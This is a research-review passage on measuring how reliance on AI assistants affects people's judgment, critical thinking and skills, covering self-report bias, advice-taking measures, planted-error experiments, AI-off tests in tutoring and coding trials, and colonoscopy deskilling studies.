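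People who want to look good can push the correlation between two scales below zero if a high score is flattering on one and unflattering on the other. Li and colleagues surveyed 982 Chinese students and found a correlation of −0.19 between AI dependency and the ability to persist with difficult work. A wish to look good could produce that whole correlation if it correlated at −0.44 with reported dependency and 0.44 with reported persistence. But it probably isn't the only explanation, because students who wanted to look good would presumably also have rated their own learning highly, and dependency correlated with self-rated learning at only −0.07.

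Li and colleagues also ran a common check for this kind of distortion, which measures how much of the variation in all the items a single factor can explain. The factor explained 23%, well below the 50% at which researchers usually start to worry. But the check is weak, because an answering style on which every item loaded 0.48, nearly as strong as the style in the example above, would also explain only 23% (0.48 squared is 0.23). The researchers acknowledge that the check can't rule out subtler forms of the problem. A better safeguard is to take one of the two measures from another source, such as a test or a usage log.

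### How far people's impressions can miss

In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

That result about speed is out of date. In early 2026, METR estimated that developers from the original trial were taking 18% less time with newer tools, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures come from the study in which developers held back tasks, so METR thought the real gain was probably larger. But if developers feel faster with tools that slow them down, that feeling is still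 poor evidence that newer tools speed them up. The trial was also small and didn't measure judgment, which has no measure as direct as time.

People also misreport how much they use technology. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found that reported use correlated with logged use at only 0.38, and that scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated with logged use at 0.25. The second correlation could be low even if people answered accurately, because heavy use need not be a problem. The first is more worrying for studies that compare heavy and light users of AI, because self-reports may put many people in the wrong group. Most of this research concerned phones and other digital media, and people may remember their chatbot use better or worse.

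Researchers can't correct self-ratings by assuming that everyone exaggerates. In a study of 288 teachers that Verí describes, some overestimated their understanding of AI, some underestimated it and some were about right.

### Two surveys about critical thinking

Lee and colleagues asked each of their 319 participants for three real examples of using AI at work, which gave them 936 usable examples. Participants said that they had thought critically in 555 of these, or 59%. They also rated their confidence in the AI for each task from 1 to 5. Each extra point went with a fall of 0.69 in the log odds of reporting critical thinking:

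$$e^{-0.69} \approx 0.50$$

Each extra point of confidence went with half the odds, but each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task went with odds about 30% higher.

The researchers say their analysis doesn't establish that confidence in AI causes people to think less critically. People may have had more confidence in the AI on tasks where it was reliable and needed less checking, or they may have lost confidence after checking and finding mistakes. A general habit of agreeing is a less likely explanation, because participants' overall trust in AI, rated on a separate scale, had almost no relation to whether they reported critical thinking.

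The survey also asked how much effort six kinds of thinking took with AI compared with working without it. Participants reported less effort in 79% of examples for comprehension and 55% for evaluation. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have thought just as critically with the AI's support, handed the critical thinking over to it, or done less of it. The researchers also noticed that some participants confused an easier task with less critical thinking, which may explain some of the answers. Everyone in the survey used AI at work at least weekly, 72% were under 35, and nobody took a test. Some reported gains, including a man who studied the AI's corrections to an email and said that his later emails "required less correction". The design can support claims about what such people notice in their own work, but not about whether AI weakened or improved anyone's ability to think.

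In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), the study of 666 people mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Gerlich concluded that heavier users scored lower on critical thinking partly because they offloaded more of their thinking. The safety report describes the scores as self-assessments, but PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025) reports a mixture of self-assessment and performance tests. The difference matters because an answering style can inflate the link between two sets of self-ratings much more easily than the link between a self-rating and a test.

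The offloading explanation has the same weakness as the Army's claim that training prevented illness by making soldiers more adaptable, because nobody randomly assigned people to use AI or to offload. Using an AI tool to find an answer is also a form of offloading, so the two would tend to go together whatever happened to critical thinking. Gerlich interviewed 50 of the participants about how they saw their own dependence on AI. Such interviews can show whether people believe they think less than they used to, and why. To find out whether they are right, a researcher would have to give them a task that requires thinking and measure how well they do it.

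## Testing judgment while the AI is available

The simplest test uses a question with a known answer. In the standard experiment, a person answers it alone, sees an AI's advice and then answers again. The difference between the two answers shows how far the advice moved the person, and comparing both with the correct answer shows whether the change was an improvement. Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from one another.

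### How far advice moves people

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight on advice. Suppose a woman guesses that a train journey takes 40 minutes, an assistant tells her 60, and she changes her estimate to 55. Then

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}} = \frac{55 - 40}{60 - 40} = 0.75$$

She moved three-quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored it, 0.5 that she weighted it equally with her own guess, and 1 that she adopted it. Values outside this range are possible but probably make up less than 5% of cases, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). The measure works badly when the first guess is close to the advice. If she had guessed 58 and ended at 61, her weight would be 1.5, although she changed her guess by only three minutes.

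*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reports that the average weight people place on advice is commonly 0.2 to 0.3. The paper models people as declining advice, adopting it or compromising, because an average can hide very different behaviour. An average of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, or that one person in four copied it and the rest ignored it. Researchers studying autonomy would want to know about the people who copied.

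The weight also doesn't measure the quality of the advice. The woman should have moved her estimate further if the journey takes 60 minutes, but kept her original estimate if it takes 40.

### Good advice and bad advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) developed two measures that take the quality of the advice into account. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

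Suppose a man answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 30 of them he is wrong and the AI is right, and he switches to the AI's answer on 24 of those. On another 10 he is right and the AI is wrong, and he keeps his answer on 4.

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80 \qquad\qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.40$$

He accepts most of the good advice, but he also gives up most of the correct answers that the AI disagrees with. On the remaining 60 questions, he and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because when he keeps his answer, he could be relying on either the AI or himself.

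Some researchers also report how often people's final answers match the AI's, or how often people switch answers after disagreeing with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines both rates alongside the two measures above. On their own, these simpler rates can be identical for very different people. The table compares the man with two other people who gave the same first answers and saw the same advice. It assumes that 54 of the 60 answers they shared with the AI were right and 6 were wrong.

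| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers matching the AI's | Switches after disagreement | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 0.80 | 0.40 | 90% | 75% | 82 |
| Someone who spots every error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 75% | 94 |
| Someone who accepts every error | 0.67 | 0.00 | 90% | 75% | 74 |

All three started with 64 correct answers, so even the person who accepted every error did better with the AI than without it.

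Combining Schemmer's two measures into one score can hide poor performance on one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations and 40.0% without, which gives no sign that explanations helped them catch errors.

Real people are often more stubborn than the man in the example. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When advice conflicted with their first answers, people adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

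The AI gave correct conflicting advice in 21% of all cases and wrong conflicting advice in 13%. People ended up right in about 17 or 18 of every 34 disagreements, but would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI. More deference would have helped on average, though not in every dataset. For example, people judging book reviews were slightly more accurate than the AI.

Asking people for a first answer may lead them to defend it when the AI disagrees. Berger and colleagues also looked at how a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, judged the disputed cases. These people sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice the rate at which the original people adopted its advice. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home often has no first answer to defend, which is a reason to study people who can consult an AI from the start.

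### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Most advice experiments record whether people end up right or wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) also recorded whether people declined to answer, which good judgment sometimes requires.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They randomly chose who had access to AI advice. They picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often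 people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders of the payment rule | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers appear automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

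With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Yet people with AI were more confident. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, they averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. With money at stake, the averages were slightly closer, at 73.5 and 37.7.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when people had AI, but the results did not support this. Where money had a clear effect, it was of similar size with and without AI. Money also led people to consult the AI less often, from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six in the third experiment, and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. On these figures, a paid participant with AI still lost about 36 cents over the six questions and one without AI lost about 3 cents, while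 someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. It uses "offloading" only when the person keeps thinking about the task. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles for which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

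In the first experiment, 238 of 359 people were randomly assigned a chatbot that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. These people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" it would probably have made the same mistake alone. The randomised comparison doesn't have this problem. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without the chatbot, 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

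Wrong answers therefore cost 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, including those for which people never opened the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, the loss where people did open it can be worked out in the same way as the effect of the Illinois wellness programme on its participants:

$$\frac{31.5 - 45.8}{0.528} \approx -27 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is a large loss, but the chatbot was right about as often as it was wrong, so people with it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, five points more than people without it. The chatbot also raised their confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

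Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender if someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and gave it as their own. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they did this 73% of the time. But this measure would also count someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed, because the answer alone doesn't show how much thinking went into it.

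In the third experiment, some people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%). General suspicion of the chatbot would have made them follow its right answers less often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible.

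### When deferring is rational

Participants didn't know that the researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but that holds only for someone who knew how unreliable the tool was. When they put the same film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest ones but often got the others right. A participant who had found such assistants reliable and had only a vague guess of her own had good reason to use the answer on her screen and, once she thought it was probably right, no reason to say "I don't know".

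Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Schemmer and colleagues describe an extreme case from earlier research on automation, in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. If the machine's errors follow no pattern the person can detect, her best strategy is to always follow it, yet doing so would give her a relative self-reliance of 0, the worst possible score.

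*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) recommends judging people's strategy for relying on AI rather than the outcome of each case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing people with an ideally rational person who sees the same information. Someone overrelies if, when their own answer differs from the AI's, they follow the AI more often than the rational person would. Someone who follows the AI about as often as they should can still lose points by following it on the wrong questions, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

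The man who answered 100 questions disagreed with the AI on 40 of them, and the AI was right on 30 of those. If nothing about the questions could have helped him spot its errors, a rational person would have followed it every time and got 30 right. He followed it in only 75% of the disagreements and got 28 right. By this definition he relied on the AI too little, even though he accepted six of its ten wrong answers.

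Suppose instead that careful reading would have exposed every error the AI made. A rational person would then have got all 40 questions right by following the AI on only the 30 where it was right, which is also 75% of the disagreements. The man would have relied on it the right amount, and his 12 lost answers would all be discrimination loss. A researcher has to know what clues he had before calling him overreliant.

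Defenders of rigged advice can reply that it is meant to test whether people would notice an error, not to estimate how often assistants mislead people. There are also signs that participants could have done better. In the film experiments, people with AI must have given up some answers that they would otherwise have got right, although some of those would have been lucky guesses. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, money and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the feedback also taught people that this particular chatbot was often wrong, and a rational person would have trusted it less as a result.

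Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people assistants that are right 50%, 80% or 99% of the time, letting them learn how accurate their assistant is, and then giving everyone the same few wrong answers. Rational people would accept more of those errors from the more accurate assistants. If people accepted just as many from the least accurate one, their deference would not depend on accuracy.

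### When errors become rare

Planting errors may seem artificial, but waiting for natural ones becomes impractical as assistants improve. Only cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong count towards relative self-reliance. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 96 \text{ cases}$$

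If people know the right answer to half of the questions that the AI gets wrong, the number of questions needed grows quickly. In the data from Berger and colleagues, they knew a little over half.

| AI error rate | Share of questions that count | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 960 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3,840 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 19,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 192,000 |

If the AI gets 1% of answers wrong, someone who asks 20 questions a day would need more than two and a half years to encounter enough errors. Researchers could pool data from many people, but they would learn only the group's average and would have to check all 19,200 answers to find the wrong ones. Even these numbers may be too low, because the remaining errors are likely to be on hard questions, and people may not know the answers to those either.

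A reasonable compromise is to give several hundred people a mostly accurate assistant that includes one or two planted errors for each person. Researchers should tell participants about the errors afterwards so that nobody continues to believe them.

### Choices with no right answer

None of these accuracy measures works for a woman deciding whether to lend her brother money. She could rate her willingness from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an assistant, and a researcher could calculate her weight on advice from the two ratings. But a weight of 0.75 might mean that she gave in, or that the assistant reminded her of something important. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect in such decisions and potentially more consequential.

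*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers on personal and moral questions, cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A test that looks only for changed decisions would miss this. If the woman already wanted to refuse, and the assistant told her to refuse because family members never repay loans, her decision would stay the same, but she might accept a belief about her brother that she would normally reject.

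When a task has no right answer, researchers can compare the result with what people said they wanted. Suppose a man lists the points he wants to make to his landlord before he asks an assistant for a draft, and the draft offers to accept half the refund, which he never suggested. If he deletes the offer, he is still deciding what the letter says. If he leaves it in, the researcher can ask why. He may have missed it, or he may have decided that half is fair, which would be a change of mind rather than a loss of autonomy. The researcher would have to make sure that the landlord never received the letter.

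### Watching how people work

In open-ended tasks, where the assistant produces a page of text instead of a single answer, researchers could measure several behaviours, including editing. Counting edits wouldn't work, because a user who gave clear instructions may need to change nothing, while another might polish every sentence and still miss the offer to the landlord.

Checking sources is another candidate. Researchers could record whether people open the sources that an assistant cites, and whether they notice one that does not support the claim. But people with good judgment don't check everything. Checking is worth the effort only if

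$$\text{chance of an error} \times \text{cost of the error} > \text{cost of checking}$$

A five-minute check on an answer with a 1% chance of error isn't worth making if the error would waste two hours, because the expected saving is only 1.2 minutes. If the error would waste 20 hours, the expected saving is 12 minutes and the check is worth making. A useful measure would therefore compare how often people check when a mistake would be serious with how often they check when it would be minor.

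Reading an AI's explanation may feel like checking its answer while doing little to verify it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured separately whether people used the AI's explanations and whether they used the underlying evidence. People who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while people who used the evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. These self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.43 with actually following the AI's advice.

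Follow-up questions are harder to interpret. Someone who asks "What would change your answer?" seems to be still thinking, but someone who asks "Are you sure?" may only want reassurance. A researcher could look at what people do with the reply, such as whether they drop a plan after the assistant says the plan rests on a guess.

Marking the finished work is simpler but may end up measuring the assistant. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of someone who just sends back the AI's output the "AI floor". Their model shows how much a high floor reduces what a task reveals about the person:

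$$\text{share of information left} = 1 - \frac{\text{AI floor}}{\text{person's chance of success}}$$

If copying succeeds 60% of the time and a capable person succeeds 80%, only a quarter of the information is left, so the test needs about four times as many tasks to be equally precise. Each new model can raise the success rate of copying, so Peh and colleagues recommend measuring it again whenever the model changes. They also suggest separate checking tasks, in which people look for errors in finished work. Researchers should count false alarms as well as errors found, because someone who flagged every sentence would find every error.

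### Habits that form over months

The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave involved six or seven questions and a chatbot that was new to participants. Shaw and Nave describe their results as a snapshot and note that people who use AI repeatedly learn from feedback and change how much they trust the AI. Regular users might learn where their assistant tends to fail and check it better than newcomers would. Or they might stop checking after a hundred good answers, which might be sensible as long as the assistant stayed the same.

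Users might also stop forming an opinion before they ask the assistant. The standard experiment can't detect this, because it makes everyone give an answer first. Shaw and Nave's design comes closer, because people could open the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. Repeating such a test every few months could show whether people start asking sooner. Researchers would need to use the same version of the assistant each time, since people might ask sooner only because it had improved. The test still couldn't show whether people had lost the ability to work out the answer themselves, because the assistant would always be available.

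## Testing people after the AI is taken away

An AI-off test, like the one that ended each fraction experiment, shows what people can do once the assistant is gone. If people randomly assigned to practice with an assistant then do worse than the control group, they may have lost a skill, but they may instead have never gained it, be trying less hard, or have got used to working differently.

### Three short trials

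Besides the two fraction experiments, Liu and colleagues ran a third trial, on reading comprehension, which brought the total to 1,222 participants. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would answer the other. They practised on five problems and then did three more for the test. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the assistant was GPT-5.

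Liu and colleagues also measured persistence. Participants could skip any problem, there was no penalty for wrong answers, and pay didn't depend on the score, so the researchers treated a skip as a decision to give up. In the reading trial, they also treated any answer given in under five seconds as giving up, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

| Trial | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
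|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had practised with the assistant solved fewer problems in all three trials. The gap in reading was *d* = −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.73 to −0.11). They also skipped more problems, but in the second fraction trial, the largest of the three, that difference could easily be due to chance. Roughly pooling the second and third trials, which avoid the first trial's problem with dropouts, gives an effect on skipping of about 0.17 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.32). This is some evidence of lower persistence, but it only weakly supports the paper's statement that people "stop trying", since those who had practised with the assistant in the second trial still attempted 90% of the test problems.

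The two measures also overlap, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In each trial, the extra skips equal about half of the gap in correct answers (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13). Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the other half of the gap would remain, although half-hearted attempts could explain some of that too.

In the first trial, only the assistant group had something removed from the screen before the test. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the later control groups a sidebar too, with either worked solutions they had already seen or general reading tips, such as reading the question first, and removed it at the same moment. This controls for the change in the screen, but much less for the annoyance of losing a tool that was doing the work, since few people will miss tips like these.

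How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, those who mainly asked it for answers skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 5% of those who asked for hints and 7% of the control group. But people chose for themselves how to use it. If the assistant made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the correction from the Illinois wellness trial gives the effect of copying on the share of problems solved:

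$$\frac{0.71 - 0.77}{0.61} \approx -0.10$$

Copying would then have caused a loss of about 10 percentage points, slightly less than the 12-point gap between the copiers and the control group. The assumption could be wrong, because hints may also help or harm. Randomising the kind of help people get would be better.

### A tutor that withholds the answer

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested pupils without AI after they had practised with it at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in total, to one of three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. During practice, one group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4,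 but had the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The control group practised with textbooks and notes.

| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Difference with GPT Base | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| Difference with GPT Tutor | +36.1 | −0.4 |

Exam scores had a standard deviation of 27.7, so the 5.4-point loss with GPT Base was about 0.19 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.04 to 0.35), close to the loss in the second fraction trial. The paper's headline figure of 17% expresses the same loss as a share of the control group's low average. The difference with GPT Tutor was about −0.01 standard deviations (interval roughly −0.11 to 0.08), so any harm or benefit was probably small.

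In some ways this is a stronger test than the online trials. The exam counted towards pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try, and the control group also lost something useful when it put its books away. But practice counted towards grades too, which gave pupils a reason to copy.

Most pupils apparently used GPT Base to get answers, since their most common message simply asked for one. When the researchers asked it for answers, it was right only 51% of the time, so pupils might have done badly in the exam because they had learned its mistakes. But its logical errors, which lowered practice scores, had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems, though there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor both gave hints and was more accurate, so the trial can't fully separate the two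 effects, but the error analysis suggests that the hints did most to protect pupils.

Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results, though on average it had not.

### When AI help raises later scores

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores. Other trials have found learning gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on problems from four areas of maths with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no help. The learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help. Gains were also higher with ChatGPT's hints than with the human tutors' hints in all four areas, but the differences could be due to chance.

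This doesn't contradict the Turkish result. Learners who get no help are easy to outperform, whereas the Turkish control group had just had a lesson and had its books open. Hints written in advance also make it harder to ask for the answer and move on.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues later tested a different improvement, which they discuss in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*. One group of students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem based on the student's performance and conversations with an AI tutor. Personalised sequences raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations without adding teaching time. The groups differed only in how their problems were chosen, so this is good evidence for personalisation, but it can't show whether students learn more with an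 AI tutor than without one.

According to the article, 0.15 standard deviations equals six to nine months of extra learning "by some estimates". By that conversion, GPT Base would have set the Turkish pupils back eight to twelve months in six hours of class, which is hard to believe.

Gains need the same scrutiny as losses. Someone who enjoys a new tutor may try harder in a test that afternoon, and the benefit may fade, as the benefits of the English resilience lessons did. Students may also learn more only because they practise for longer, in which case a less enjoyable method that got them to practise as much would work as well.

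### Programmers learning something new

The adults in the fraction trials already knew some arithmetic, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a skill that was new to all its participants. They were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could write the entire solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

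The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*d* = 0.74). Each group had only 26 people, so the uncertainty is large, with *d* ranging from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The effect was more than twice as large (*d* = 1.7) in an earlier pilot with 20 people. The chatbot group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total interacting with the chatbot.

Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They knew how to program but were new to Trio, so experience in a field may not protect people when they learn something new within it.

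Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group learned from its mistakes. A typical control participant ran into three errors and had to fix them, while a typical chatbot user ran into one. The groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding bugs, which fits this explanation, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted chatbot users into six patterns. Groups that asked only about concepts, or asked for explanations as well as code, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while groups that left the coding or debugging to the chatbot averaged between 24% and 39%. These differences are large, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, and each group had only two to seven people. The 86% is the average of two people. The results therefore don't prove that any of the patterns is an effective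 study method.

Shen and Tamkin expected more harm from coding agents, which require even less effort from the user than a chatbot does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

### Doctors before and after AI

Deskilling, in the ordinary sense, means losing a skill one once had. The best-known evidence of it with AI is observational, meaning that nobody randomly assigned the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. It covers only procedures that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

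*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nineteen doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this fall as "6%", which makes it sound smaller than it was. If AI caused the fall, it would matter to patients.

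Several other things could have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so doctors may have been rushed (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). More than half of those 1,382 used AI. If patients with more adenomas tended to get it, doctors would have found fewer in the remaining procedures even if their skill hadn't changed. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates. Chance alone tends to produce that pattern, because a centre that has had a lucky three months usually does worse in the next three.

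The confidence interval is about as wide as it would be if the analysis ignored clustering by doctor. Only 19 doctors did the procedures, so the true uncertainty may be larger. Budzyń and colleagues cautiously concluded that exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

A Norwegian study with a somewhat better design found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

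| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They appear to have kept half of the improvement afterwards, but that gain disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). There is therefore no clear sign that the AI taught them to see polyps without it. Three of these seven doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Norwegian and Polish studies counted different growths, and neither was randomised.

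Another difference is that the researchers in Norway withdrew the AI, while the Polish doctors kept using it for other patients. A doctor who switches between working with and without AI may search less actively whenever she expects an alert, and may recover once the alerts stop for good.

### Four explanations for a drop

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, when an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, when a novice never learns the skill. The Trio experiment can only have shown never-skilling, because no participant had the skill to begin with. The same is probably true of the Turkish pupils, who were still learning the material.

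Neither explanation fits the fraction trials as well. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to erase arithmetic that adults learned as children. The people who copied answers may have missed a warm-up that the control group got, or they may have resented doing by hand what the chatbot had just been doing for them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that people who watch an AI finish a task in seconds come to feel that it should take seconds. They also suggest that people who never work unaided don't find out what they are capable of.

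People may also have changed how they work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), developers reported that with AI they searched and read documentation less, and less often stepped through code with a debugger or reached deep focus. They reported fixing bugs about as much as before. A developer like this might do badly on her first day without AI because she is used to relying on it, and do well on the third, once she is used to working from documentation again.

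These explanations predict different results, which researchers can check.

| Explanation | Compared with the person's own earlier score | A week later, still without AI | With pay for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Lower | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Skill never gained | About the same, while the control group improves | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Less effort, or annoyance at losing the tool | Lower | Gap mostly closes | Gap shrinks |
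| Changed way of working | Lower | Gap closes as old habits return | Gap remains until people remember the old method |

In an invented example, a group that had used an assistant scores 0.20 standard deviations below a control group right after losing it, and 0.02 below a week later. A lost skill would not normally come back in a week without practice, so the result suggests withdrawal, a temporary reaction to losing the tool. A researcher who tested people only right after the loss would have reported deskilling.

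The gap could also close because the control group forgot what it had learned, rather than because the assistant group recovered, so the researcher has to look at each group's scores as well as the difference. The study also has to be large enough to tell a gap of 0.02 from one of 0.20. With 250 people in each group, the interval around 0.02 would run from about −0.16 to 0.20, so the gap might not have changed. With 1,000 in each, it would run from about −0.07 to 0.11, which excludes 0.20.

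### Building a better test

Liu and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin all tested people straight after practice. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a design that adds a delayed test. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, in supervised sessions. They took unaided tests immediately and again a week later. Because the first test is itself practice, it would be better still if some randomly chosen people took only the later one.

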